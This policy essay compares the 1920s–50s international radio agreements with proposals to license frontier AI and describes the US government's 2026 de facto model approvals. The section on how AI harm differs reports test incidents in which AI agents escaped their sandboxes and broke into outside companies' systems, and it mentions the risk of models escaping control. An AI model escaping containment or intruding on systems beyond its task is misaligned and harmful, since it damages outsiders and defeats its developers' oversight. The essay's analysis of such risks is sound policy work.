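Governments met in Washington from October 4 to November 25, 1927, to write worldwide rules for radio. Hoover presided and called it the "largest international conference of history," according to *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington* (1928). Delegates signed the main convention for 78 governments. Other counts of the participants are slightly higher, partly because some colonies signed separately. *The International Radiotelegraph Conference of Washington, 1927* (Terrelle, 1927) reports nearly 300 government delegates and about 75 representatives of communications companies and other organizations. According to *The Law of Radio Broadcasting* (Socolow, 1939), the Soviet Union was the only country with an important communications system that did not attend.

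The conference produced the first international table of frequency allocations, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which now maintains the rules. An allocation specifies what a band may be used for. Deciding who may use a particular channel within the band is called assignment. The table reserved 285 to 315 kHz for radio beacons, for example, and 485 to 515 kHz for distress calls and other ship traffic. It gave 550 to 1,300 kHz to broadcasting. Broadcasters shared 1,300 to 1,500 kHz with ships, which used a single frequency in that range.

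ITU's *General Regulations annexed to the International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1928) left governments free to assign any frequency to any station as long as it didn't interfere with another country's services. They had to follow the regulations' frequency table only for stations likely to cause serious international interference. A new station had to avoid, as far as possible, interfering with international services whose frequencies another government had already registered with a central bureau. This favored countries that had built their stations early.

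Under one of the stricter rules, governments agreed to phase out spark transmitters, which sent bursts of fading waves instead of a steady wave. Land stations had to stop using them by 1935 and nearly all other stations by 1940.

The regulations also required every private transmitter to have a license from its own government. Without that rule, a government could have agreed to the table and then found, as Hoover had, that it could not make a station comply. But the regulations set no criteria for choosing license holders, so a country could have auctioned its licenses or assigned them by lottery and still met its obligations.

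The table divided frequencies among services but not among countries, which was its main weakness for broadcasters. The United States and Mexico could both use any channel in the broadcast band, and the regulations did not settle which country's stations should give way if they interfered with each other. In 1939, Socolow still considered it an open question whether conventions could control broadcasting without assigning frequencies to particular countries.

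### Stations on the Mexican border

Neighboring countries could make that kind of division themselves, as they did at a 1929 conference in Ottawa for frequencies from 1,500 to 6,000 kHz, above the broadcast band. Of the channels that only one country could use, the United States received 112, Canada and Newfoundland 38, and Cuba 5. Mexico is not listed as a party in the U.S. State Department's *Arrangement between the United States, Canada, Cuba, and Newfoundland*.

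The American plan of 1928 set aside six channels for Canada and none for Mexico, and in 1932 the United States and Canada confirmed and extended their arrangement in an exchange of letters. In 1933, a conference in Mexico City failed, mainly because the countries could not agree on how many clear channels Mexico should get. American and Canadian stations already occupied all 96 channels on the broadcast band, so Mexico would have had almost nowhere to broadcast if it had strictly followed the Washington rule against interfering with other countries' services.

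Mexico licensed powerful stations just south of the border, some run by Americans for American audiences. John Brinkley opened XER in 1931 at Villa Acuña, across the Rio Grande from Del Rio, Texas, after losing his license for KFKB. Its successor, XERA, used up to 500,000 watts, ten times the limit for regular American stations. Ten times the power makes a signal about 3.2 times as strong at the same distance. At night, people could hear Brinkley across much of the United States.

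Congress could not close a transmitter in Mexico, so it regulated studios in the United States. Section 325(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 required an FCC permit for anyone who supplied programs from a U.S. studio to a foreign station that Americans could hear consistently. Brinkley had at first talked to XER's listeners over a telephone line from the United States, and the law gave the FCC a way to stop that. But a speaker could still cross the border and use a studio in Mexico.

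Mexico may have licensed these stations for the investment, to gain leverage over Washington, or both. The stations gave the United States a strong reason to offer Mexico channels of its own.

### The agreement signed at Havana

On December 13, 1937, the United States, Canada, Mexico, Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic signed the *North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement*. It recognized each country's sovereign right to use every channel, but limited how countries could exercise that right until technology could eliminate interference across borders.

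The agreement extended the band to 1,600 kHz, which made 106 channels: 59 clear, 41 regional and 6 local. Every country could use the regional channels, normally with up to 5,000 watts, and the local ones with up to 250. The countries divided the clear channels by giving each country priority for a certain number of stations. The most protected stations, Class I-A, used at least 50,000 watts and had a claim to interference-free reception throughout their own country.

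| Country | Stations with priority | Class I-A stations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 | at least 25 |
| Mexico | 15 | 6 |
| Canada | 14 | 6 |
| Cuba | 9 | 1 |
| Newfoundland | 2 | 0 |
| Dominican Republic | 1 | 0 |
| Haiti | 1 | 0 |

(The totals for Cuba and Newfoundland include five stations that received special permission to use higher power on regional channels.)

The United States still had 60 percent of the priorities, but Mexico, which previously had no reserved channels, now had as many Class I-A stations as Canada. A country that left a clear channel unused for a year could lose it to the others.

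*The Havana Treaty of 1937*, by the Canadian broadcasting engineer Eastwood, explains that most Class I-A stations had no other station on their channel at night on the continent. Class I-B stations had 10,000 to 50,000 watts and usually shared a channel with one distant station. Two Class I-B stations on the same channel were presumed to interfere under the agreement if they were less than 1,800 miles apart, so the governments had to consult on directional antennas, which weaken a signal in chosen directions, or other precautions. From 1,800 to 2,800 miles, the country complaining of interference had to prove it. Beyond 2,800 miles, neither station needed a directional antenna.

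A weaker Class II station could also use a clear channel if it protected the main station from interference. It generally had to be at least 650 miles from another country's border to broadcast at night on that country's Class I-A channel.

Under the agreement, no station had a right to clear reception outside its own country, which made the border stations less attractive. For example, Mexico received 1,050 kHz for a Class I-A station in Nuevo León, a state bordering Texas, but a station in New York could also use the channel. If listeners in New York heard a whistle behind the Mexican station's programs, the station had no right to object. The agreement's main articles gave the United States a way to limit interference, but not the power to block what Mexican stations broadcast to Americans. They set no maximum power for Class I-A stations and no rules on the language or content of their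 programs.

Each government promised to enforce the rules on the private stations it authorized. It had to notify the others by registered letter of new stations and changes, and they had 30 days to object. If two governments' plans conflicted, the plan in the letter mailed first took priority. Any government could take an unresolved dispute to arbitration.

Cuba ratified the agreement nine days after signing it, the United States and Canada ratified it in 1938, and Mexico did so on December 29, 1939. About a thousand stations, most of those in the region, changed frequency at 3 a.m. Eastern time on March 29, 1941. Stations below 740 kHz mostly stayed where they were, while most of the others moved up by 10 to 30 kHz to use the ten new channels and leave gaps for the new Canadian and Mexican clear channels. The moves were small because the best height for an antenna tower depends on the wavelength,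 and a larger change could have made existing towers less suitable. WGY in Schenectady and KGO in Oakland, whose dispute over 790 kHz had gone to court in 1929, both moved to 810 kHz, where the agreement provided for two Class I-B stations. Mexico closed XERA in 1941.

### Why governments kept to the plan

No court or police force could make a government comply, but a country that broke the agreement usually ended up worse off. Suppose two countries each earn $10 million a year from broadcasting when both keep to the plan. If one puts extra stations on the other's channels, it earns $12 million a year until the other retaliates, after which each earns $5 million a year. If retaliation takes a month, the cheater gains about $167,000 and loses it all within the next two weeks. If the cheating stayed hidden for three years, the cheater would gain $6 million, and retaliation would take more than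 a year to cancel that gain.

Violations of a radio agreement are very hard to hide. Listeners hear the whistle of interference immediately, and engineers can measure the signal and trace it to a transmitter with direction-finding equipment. The affected country can do much of this from its own territory, which might not be possible when monitoring foreign AI developers. The Havana agreement also required stations to go silent when necessary so that engineers could identify which one was causing the interference.

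A second agreement, in 1946, created a committee of engineers with the right to enter a country and inspect its stations. Mexico did not accept this provision. McNaughten (1951), in *The Third North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement*, reports that the committee did useful work but never used its full powers to investigate interference, and that the next agreement dropped it. One likely reason is that governments could learn most of what they needed without inspections.

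Retaliation works only against a country with something to lose. In the early 1930s Mexico had no reserved channels that the United States could threaten, so it risked little by licensing the border stations. Once the agreement gave Mexico six Class I-A stations, it had a reason to protect the plan. This probably explains Mexico's cooperation better than the arbitration clause does, since Mexico could have escaped the clause by leaving the agreement on a year's notice.

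Events after the agreements expired support this explanation. The Havana agreement had a five-year term, and a 1946 agreement extended its main principles and gave Cuba 18 priority assignments, twice its original number. The 1946 agreement expired on March 29, 1949, before the countries had negotiated a replacement. Canada, Mexico and the United States informally kept following it, though they were no longer obliged to, but Cuba stopped and authorized stations that the old rules would have prohibited.

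Cuba wanted to keep those stations and get better places on American clear channels. The 1946 agreement allowed a 25,000-watt Class II station in Havana on 640 kHz, the channel used by KFI in Los Angeles. Broadcasting (1949) reported that Cuba now proposed a 50,000-watt Class I station at Santa Clara, though it would still have protected KFI. The United States did not want to change the existing plan, and the two sides reached an understanding only a few weeks before the new agreement was ready in November 1950. The new agreement let Cuba share six American clear channels, one more than in 1946. Cuba had therefore gained modestly by holding out, and no general breakdown followed.

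Mexico left the same talks on October 18, 1950, saying 75 percent of its technical needs remained unmet. It asked the others to consider spacing channels 9 kHz apart instead of 10. That would have raised the number of channels between 540 and 1,600 kHz from 107 to 118, enough to satisfy more countries without taking as many channels from the United States. But it would have lowered the pitch of the whistle between neighboring channels from 10 kHz to 9, and most of the region's roughly 3,000 stations would have had to change frequency again. The remaining delegations decided they did not know enough to redesign the whole plan and agreed only to study the idea.

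The United States did not ratify the 1950 agreement until 1960, and it made a separate agreement with Mexico in 1957. Cuba gave notice in 1980 that it was withdrawing. By then, many North American stations had spent almost forty years on the frequencies they took in March 1941.

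## Does the risk from frontier AI justify licensing as radio interference did?

Anyone with a receiver could hear radio interference, but people who want to license AI developers mainly worry about harms that have not happened yet, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Most of their proposals apply only to frontier developers, the companies building general-purpose models that are among the most capable in existence.

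### What an AI license would cover

The government could require a license at any of three stages, as Smith explained in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). A developer first needs a data center with thousands of specialized chips. It then trains the model on huge amounts of data. Finally, it deploys the model, either by letting people use it through a website or by publishing its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it. The licenses could require the companies to guard the weights against theft, test for dangerous abilities, and monitor how people use the model after release.

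A radio transmitter interferes with nobody until someone switches it on, but an AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it, so licensing only the release would miss some of the risk. For example, a foreign government could steal the weights during training, and in 2026 several models broke into other companies' computers while their developers were still testing them. Regulators could instead oversee the whole company, including its security and unreleased models.

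### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," with the power to revoke those licenses. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet.

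Senator Lindsey Graham compared the idea to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether the witnesses had in mind "an FCC kind of a system." None of them took up the comparison. Altman said he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do then. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, preferred the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and wanted developers to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted the country needed a new agency and wanted to regulate risky uses of AI, though she allowed that some tools might need a license.

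In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), submitted that June, Altman asked for "licensing or registration requirements" covering both development and release. Registration requires a company to tell the government what it is doing, whereas the government can refuse a license. The law firm Pillsbury reported that OpenAI had also called in May for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment.

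Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in a one-page framework on September 7, 2023. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* lists it as never enacted. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal covers developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report serious incidents. The regulator's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators had good reason to include these rules, because the Federal Radio Commission's first general counsel was representing stations two months before he took the job.

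The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* endorsed licenses for models like GPT-4. That example is now badly out of date because anyone can download much more capable models. A law that set its threshold at GPT-4's level would cover far more companies today than its drafters intended.

Later proposals have relied less on formal licenses. A bill by the same two senators would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and penalize those that refuse (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on published safety plans and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Interest in stronger powers returned in the summer of 2026, with a House bill to let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI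 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026) and a Senate draft to let it block their release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### Two lessons from radio

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" in his Brookings essay. He supported the standards and the new agency but opposed the license. In his experience, spectrum licensing was anti-competitive because only the chosen companies could take part, and their economic power became political power. He would set rules for the effects of AI and apply them to every provider, large or small.

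Wheeler's example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC set limits on the signal but did not tell the manufacturer how to build the toy. However, the toy also carried an FCC certification, a kind of approval available to any toy that met the limits, whereas a broadcaster needed one of a small number of channels. Wheeler's experience is therefore good evidence against licenses that are limited in number, but weaker evidence against an AI license open to every company that passes the same tests.

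Bob Topper draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He wants Congress to declare public-domain knowledge a public asset, as he says it did with the airwaves, and to create a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission as trustee of that knowledge. The commission would require AI systems to reach conclusions that are "truthful, that is, based on reason and factual evidence" (Topper).

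The analogy fails because two stations using one channel in the same place interfere with each other, while any number of developers can train models on the same book without interfering with one another. The truthfulness rule would also give officials a power much like the one the radio commission used when it closed Robert Shuler's station, partly because he had not checked his accusations. Topper's examples of misinformation include claims about the 2020 election, which a commission appointed by a president who had run in that election could hardly judge impartially.

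### How AI harm differs from interference

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an AI agent powered by two of its most capable models could find known software flaws. The agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It reached some internal datasets and credentials, and Hugging Face did not at first know whether the agent had affected customer data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

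Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others, and in August the company found a fourth intrusion, from January (Anthropic). The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given them access to the internet.

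These cases make it possible to compare the two problems without relying only on predictions:

| Question | Radio interference in the 1920s | Harm from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers? | Listeners and other stations | Often people or companies with no connection to the developer |
| How soon does the harm show? | At once | Sometimes months later |
| Can anyone trace it? | Usually, with radio equipment | Sometimes, but often only with the developer's records |
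| Does nature limit the number of operators? | Yes, the band had room for 96 channels | No, though high costs keep the number small |
| Do license holders gain from order? | Yes, through clearer reception | Mostly indirectly, through public trust |
| What can an unlicensed operator do? | Spoil a channel until inspectors find the transmitter | Run and alter any model whose weights are public |

In one respect, the third column supports compulsory rules more strongly than radio did. A station that moved onto its neighbor's frequency also spoiled its own reception, which helped Hoover's voluntary system last for years. When OpenAI's test went wrong, the harm fell on Hugging Face. Bad publicity gives OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but it doesn't make the company bear all the harm from an accident.

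AI harm can also be harder to notice and trace than the whistle of radio interference. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion. Hugging Face noticed its intruder much sooner but did not name OpenAI in its first public statement. Aaj News' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. If someone had run a downloaded model on rented computers, there might have been no developer with a record of what it did.

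The Supreme Court justified regulating broadcasters by the scarcity of frequencies, but scarcity gives no similar support to AI licensing. Chips and electricity are scarce, but companies can buy them, and one developer's model does not stop another's from working. The government could license every company that met the standard, without having to choose between applicants such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This would avoid the comparative hearings that caused so much trouble in radio. But without scarcity as a reason, supporters of AI licensing have to justify it entirely by the danger.

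The 2026 intrusions are only limited evidence of that danger. They prove that a developer can lose control of a model during a test and harm outsiders, but not that a model would cause a disaster. A company can replace stolen credentials and repair its systems.

A license also might not have prevented these accidents. Many licensing plans would themselves require tests of how well a model can break into computers. A license that required more of these tests without strict rules for containing the model could cause more accidents.

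### Pirate stations and open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the models. Wheeler compared these models to pirate radio. While he chaired the FCC, it shut down an unlicensed station in Brooklyn that consisted of a laptop connected to a transmitter in an attic. He argued in 2024 that pirate AI would also be possible because "smaller and less powerful" models were available for free.

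The gap has since become much smaller. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are only months behind the best closed ones. They are also useful for defense: Hugging Face ended up using one from the Chinese company Z.ai to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agent, according to Fortune (2026). Delangue concluded that AI safety depends on "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." His company's business depends on open models, but its use of one in an emergency is still a good argument against treating them only as a threat.

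Pirate radio makes enforcement look easier than it would be for published AI models. The Brooklyn station reached one neighborhood, and inspectors could follow its signal to the attic. A published model gives off no signal to follow, and people can copy it thousands of times, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Taking down the original does not remove the copies.

XERA, John Brinkley's station in Mexico, is a closer match because Congress could not reach its transmitter. Congress could forbid American companies to host a Chinese model, but it similarly could not make a Chinese developer apply for a license or recall copies people had already downloaded.

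Licensing could still give software companies time to prepare before unlicensed models catch up. Suppose open-weight models trail the best American ones by eight months. If an American model becomes good enough in January to find serious flaws in widely used software, an unlicensed open model will be able to do the same in September. Until then, the government could limit who used the American model, and software companies could use it to find and fix their own flaws. That delay could be very valuable, but it would help much less against a model that could design a new disease, because vaccines and other defenses could take longer to prepare.

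The license would also delay access to the model. If it took three months to get, other American customers would receive the model in April and have only a five-month lead over people using the open one. A longer review would shorten that lead further. Licensing by one country therefore makes the most sense for dangers that defenders can reduce quickly, unless other countries with advanced developers adopt similar rules.

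### Why not wait for the harm and sue?

Smith's main argument for licensing is that lawsuits come after the damage. Courts handle many dangers well because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. But that incentive is weaker when the damage could exceed what the company is able to pay.

Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected cost to the public is $10 billion. A developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $500 million. If it expects to make $2 billion from the release, it will go ahead, even though the expected cost to the public is five times that amount. Requiring insurance could narrow the gap, but insurers cannot cover unlimited losses either.

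Ordinary radio interference could spoil an evening's listening, but the damage stopped when the interfering station went off the air. Licensing AI would be closer to licensing nuclear plants, as Senator Graham suggested, because one failure might do more damage than anyone could repair or pay for.

The task also looks manageable because there are so few companies that a regulator could get to know each one well. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier developers in the United States. The radio commission had to regulate 732 stations in 1927.

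Smith notes that most experts in machine learning work in industry and academia, so an AI regulator might have to hire from the companies it supervised and could end up sharing their views. The radio commission had a similar problem with engineers, though its technical advice was still often good.

### What would an applicant have to prove?

The argument for acting early assumes that officials can recognize a dangerous model. Drug regulators can at least rely on a standard experiment, in which some patients get the drug, others get a placebo or an existing treatment, and researchers compare the results. The pill sold has the same ingredients as the one tested.

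Daniel Carpenter of Harvard studied whether a similar system could work for frontier AI. He uses the term "approval regulation" for rules that make a license depend on the results of required experiments, and he finds four ways a simple version would fit AI poorly (Carpenter 2024).

The first problem is defining the product, because a model's abilities may change when a developer connects it to new software, gives it more computing time or trains it further. Another is that nobody knows enough about some possible harms to estimate their probabilities meaningfully. A trial of 2,000 patients can show roughly how often a drug causes liver damage, but there is no comparable group of past cases from which to estimate how often a model will escape control. Harm from AI might also spread between people or between systems, unlike most side effects of a drug. Finally, many parties may be involved,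 including the company that trained the model, the one that built a product from it, and the user.

Carpenter still thinks approval may be possible, since regulators could learn from experience and from better tests. Smith also described the science of evaluating AI as "in its infancy" in early 2024, but took this as a reason to require more testing and invest in better methods. That is a reasonable argument for mandatory tests, but a weaker one for making a license depend on them. A bad test can lead regulators to reject a safe model or license a dangerous one, and the government license might make people trust the dangerous model more.

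Radio engineers could at least measure a station's frequency and estimate how far its interference would reach. The radio commission's decisions became much less predictable once it moved beyond such measurements, and an AI regulator without reliable tests could also end up judging applicants mostly by general impression.

### Would licenses protect the largest companies?

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* (May 2023) that licensing suited OpenAI because the company was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. A startup would have a reason to stay below the size at which it needed a license. Smith, who is much more sympathetic to licensing, also warns that excessive rules could secure the dominance of a few companies.

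Altman's support for licensing resembles the National Association of Broadcasters' support for limits on new stations in 1925. The resemblance is a reason to examine the details of his proposal, but not proof that he was wrong about the danger. Broadcasters gained because the government refused to admit more rivals, whereas an AI license with no limit on the number of licensees would protect incumbents mainly through its cost.

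How much protection that gives depends on where the threshold is. Suppose a license costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and delay. That would add 1 percent to the costs of a company spending $2 billion on a model, and 20 percent to those of a startup spending $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a license confined to those systems would probably not deter many serious competitors. It would be a serious obstacle if the threshold stayed fixed while training costs fell.

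The usual threshold for regulating a model has been the amount of computing used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million. That month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

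They also point out that nobody has settled what counts as training. Developers use one model to write practice material for another, and it is unclear whether the computing used for that counts toward the second model's total. The same question arises when developers restart a failed training run, and would arise if a future model kept learning after release. A company near the limit would have an incentive to choose a counting method that kept its total below it.

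They propose regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever the size of any particular model. A regulator could then look at security, the handling of secret research and the risk of sabotage by employees. It could also oversee tests of unreleased models, like the ones that went wrong in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, similarly varies its requirements with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

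Radio history offers some support for regulating companies directly, because in 1941 the FCC could regulate NBC and CBS only through their stations' licenses. But company-based rules could miss a small firm that made a dangerous model cheaply. They also do not settle what the company should have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave that open, and their proposal could work with requirements ranging from public reports to a license.

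### Could a license become a form of censorship?

Americans for Prosperity also called AI licensing a "backhanded attempt to license speech" and asked whether a conservative chatbot named GIPPR would get a license. The concern was speculative for AI in 2023, but it had plenty of precedent in the FCC's dealings with broadcasters.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether AI models or their output count as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat training algorithms, model weights and output differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since researchers write and discuss them. It probably does not protect the weights, because they are machine instructions that no person can read as an argument. But people use AI systems to write things they want to say, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect much of the output as the user's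 speech.

If the First Amendment does apply, requiring a license to release a model would be a prior restraint, because the developer would need permission in advance. Mark and Scher think courts could still allow it with four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts might not require these safeguards for rules unrelated to the content of a model's output. But a test of whether a chatbot will output instructions for making a biological weapon is about content, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrow and served a compelling purpose.

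Preventing terrorist attacks would probably qualify. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from training designated terrorist organizations even in peaceful activities, without proof of a planned attack. Mark and Scher are less sure that a court would accept a more speculative danger, such as a model escaping human control. They also acknowledge that safety training can accidentally alter a model's political slant, so even a narrow rule about weapons could affect other speech.

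The Radio Act would do badly on these criteria. Its standard was vague, applicants had to show that they would serve the public interest, and the commission could put off a decision on a station by giving it short renewals. An AI law could avoid the vagueness by listing specific dangers, which would give officials much less room to punish opinions than Topper's test of truthfulness would. It could also set a deadline for decisions.

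The burden of proof is a harder problem. Marcus wanted a developer to prove that its model was safe enough, as a drug company must. The free-speech safeguards would instead make the government prove that the model was too dangerous to release. Because there is no agreed test for many of the worst dangers, whichever side had to prove its case would often lose.

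## What legal authority does the US government have to approve AI models?

No federal statute requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the launch of one of its own because officials asked it to. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for government permission that no law requires.

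### From the June order to the December deadlines

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and had mainly tried to override state AI safety laws.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models," which the director of the National Security Agency would identify using classified tests of hacking ability. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners," and could work with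 officials to choose those partners. The same section states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls forced Anthropic to remove both models from public access. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office. The think tank does not explain how the controls ended. The terms on which they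 ended would show what a developer had to change or promise to get a model back on the market.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but wrote that at the government's request it was "starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners." Altman called this "bad news." Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Officials decided when the model could move from trusted partners to the public, and the June order contained no test for that decision.

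By late July the voluntary framework was close to final, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported doubts about how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary. At the start of August the White House invited AI companies to review the framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026), but did not publish it.

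On August 4, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Mark Warner's office, 2026). They asked in a letter which laws the administration planned to use and how any restrictions would fit with the June order (Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The framework was still secret in October. Among other things, the public did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

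The administration also sought promises about how companies would run themselves. On September 30 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which called for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball described this as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3 the White House task force and the companies set deadlines under a "nonbinding accord," a description Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes from Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

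### Voluntary review or licensing?

The administration states in the June order that developers take part by choice and that the government has created no license. The Center for American Progress replies that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one. When officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch, the company had just seen them take a competitor's models off the market.

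The Center for American Progress also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order. The controls contradicted the order's spirit, but probably not its text. The disclaimer applies only to the section on reviewing models, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A developer therefore could not safely rely on the order to protect its models from Commerce's controls.

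What happened to GPT-5.6 can fairly be called de facto licensing, since OpenAI waited for permission and then received it. It is harder to tell from outside whether the practice continued, because a company that delays a launch after a private request doesn't have to tell anyone. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described the administration's approach in December as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release.

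### What export-control law allows

Export controls let the government require a license before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's export regulations rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress wrote that law to protect national security and foreign policy interests, chiefly by keeping technology with military uses away from rival countries, not to decide which software Americans could use.

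*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an Institute for Law & AI memorandum written before the events of 2026, explains how the regulations might cover AI models anyway. Software and data count as items that Commerce can control, and "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States.

This definition probably explains how an export rule could close a service to Americans. A company with millions of users usually does not know their citizenship, so its surest way to exclude foreigners is to close the service to everyone.

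The Commerce Department has a list of more than 3,000 controlled items, but it can sometimes act against a company without changing the list. Some of its rules let it send an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular action needs a license. Such a letter would suit a restriction on two models from one developer. Commerce can send one without issuing a public rule, which would also explain why members of Congress had to ask what authority it had used.

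The regulations generally do not cover software that its owner has published for anyone to copy, which should exempt most open-weight models. Officials therefore have the most power over developers that keep their weights secret, even though those developers can still withdraw a model, unlike developers that have published its weights.

The other limit is that export controls may not cover online services. A person who uses Claude through a website receives its answers, while the model itself stays on the company's computers. A court might doubt that Anthropic exports the model by letting a foreigner ask it questions. The government could reply that foreign users benefit from the dangerous ability either way. That is a good reason to pass a new law, but it is weaker support for reading "export" to include online access.

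Other statutes offer partial substitutes. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to direct industry toward military needs. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's power to collect information to require developers to report on training and safety tests. The Act also lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects those companies from antitrust suits. The memorandum suggests that such agreements could support a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime." But Trump's June order cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and did not invoke this power.

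The memorandum also considers section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which succeeded the President's emergency power over radio stations in the 1927 Act, but rates it as less promising. Its short answer to whether existing law could support a full licensing system is "no."

### Hoover in 1925 and Commerce in 2026

Herbert Hoover also relied on voluntary cooperation, backed by a power whose limits were unclear. The Intercity court had remarked that he could choose wavelengths, and an inspector could seal a transmitter. Lutnick's department had export controls and one recent example of their use. Hoover could reward a cooperative station with a better wavelength, and the 2026 framework offered developers a say in who received their models early. Companies in both periods had good reason to agree even if they doubted that the government could force them to.

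The 1912 Act required Hoover to license every qualified applicant, so he lost when applicants and stations challenged his power in court. The 2018 Act, by contrast, gives officials wide discretion over what to control and which licenses to grant. It also exempts most of their decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic could have argued that online access is not an export, but its legal position would have been much weaker than Zenith's in 1926.

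A court test is also less likely than it was in Hoover's time. Hoover faced dozens of rejected applicants who could have sued, and Zenith had very little airtime to lose. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and one of them could lose a whole generation of products in a long dispute with the government. A twelve-day wait is much less damaging than a lawsuit, so OpenAI's decision to cooperate is weak evidence that it thought the request was lawful. Some developers will fight the government in court, though. Anthropic was already doing so over the Defense Department's attempt to designate it a supply-chain risk.

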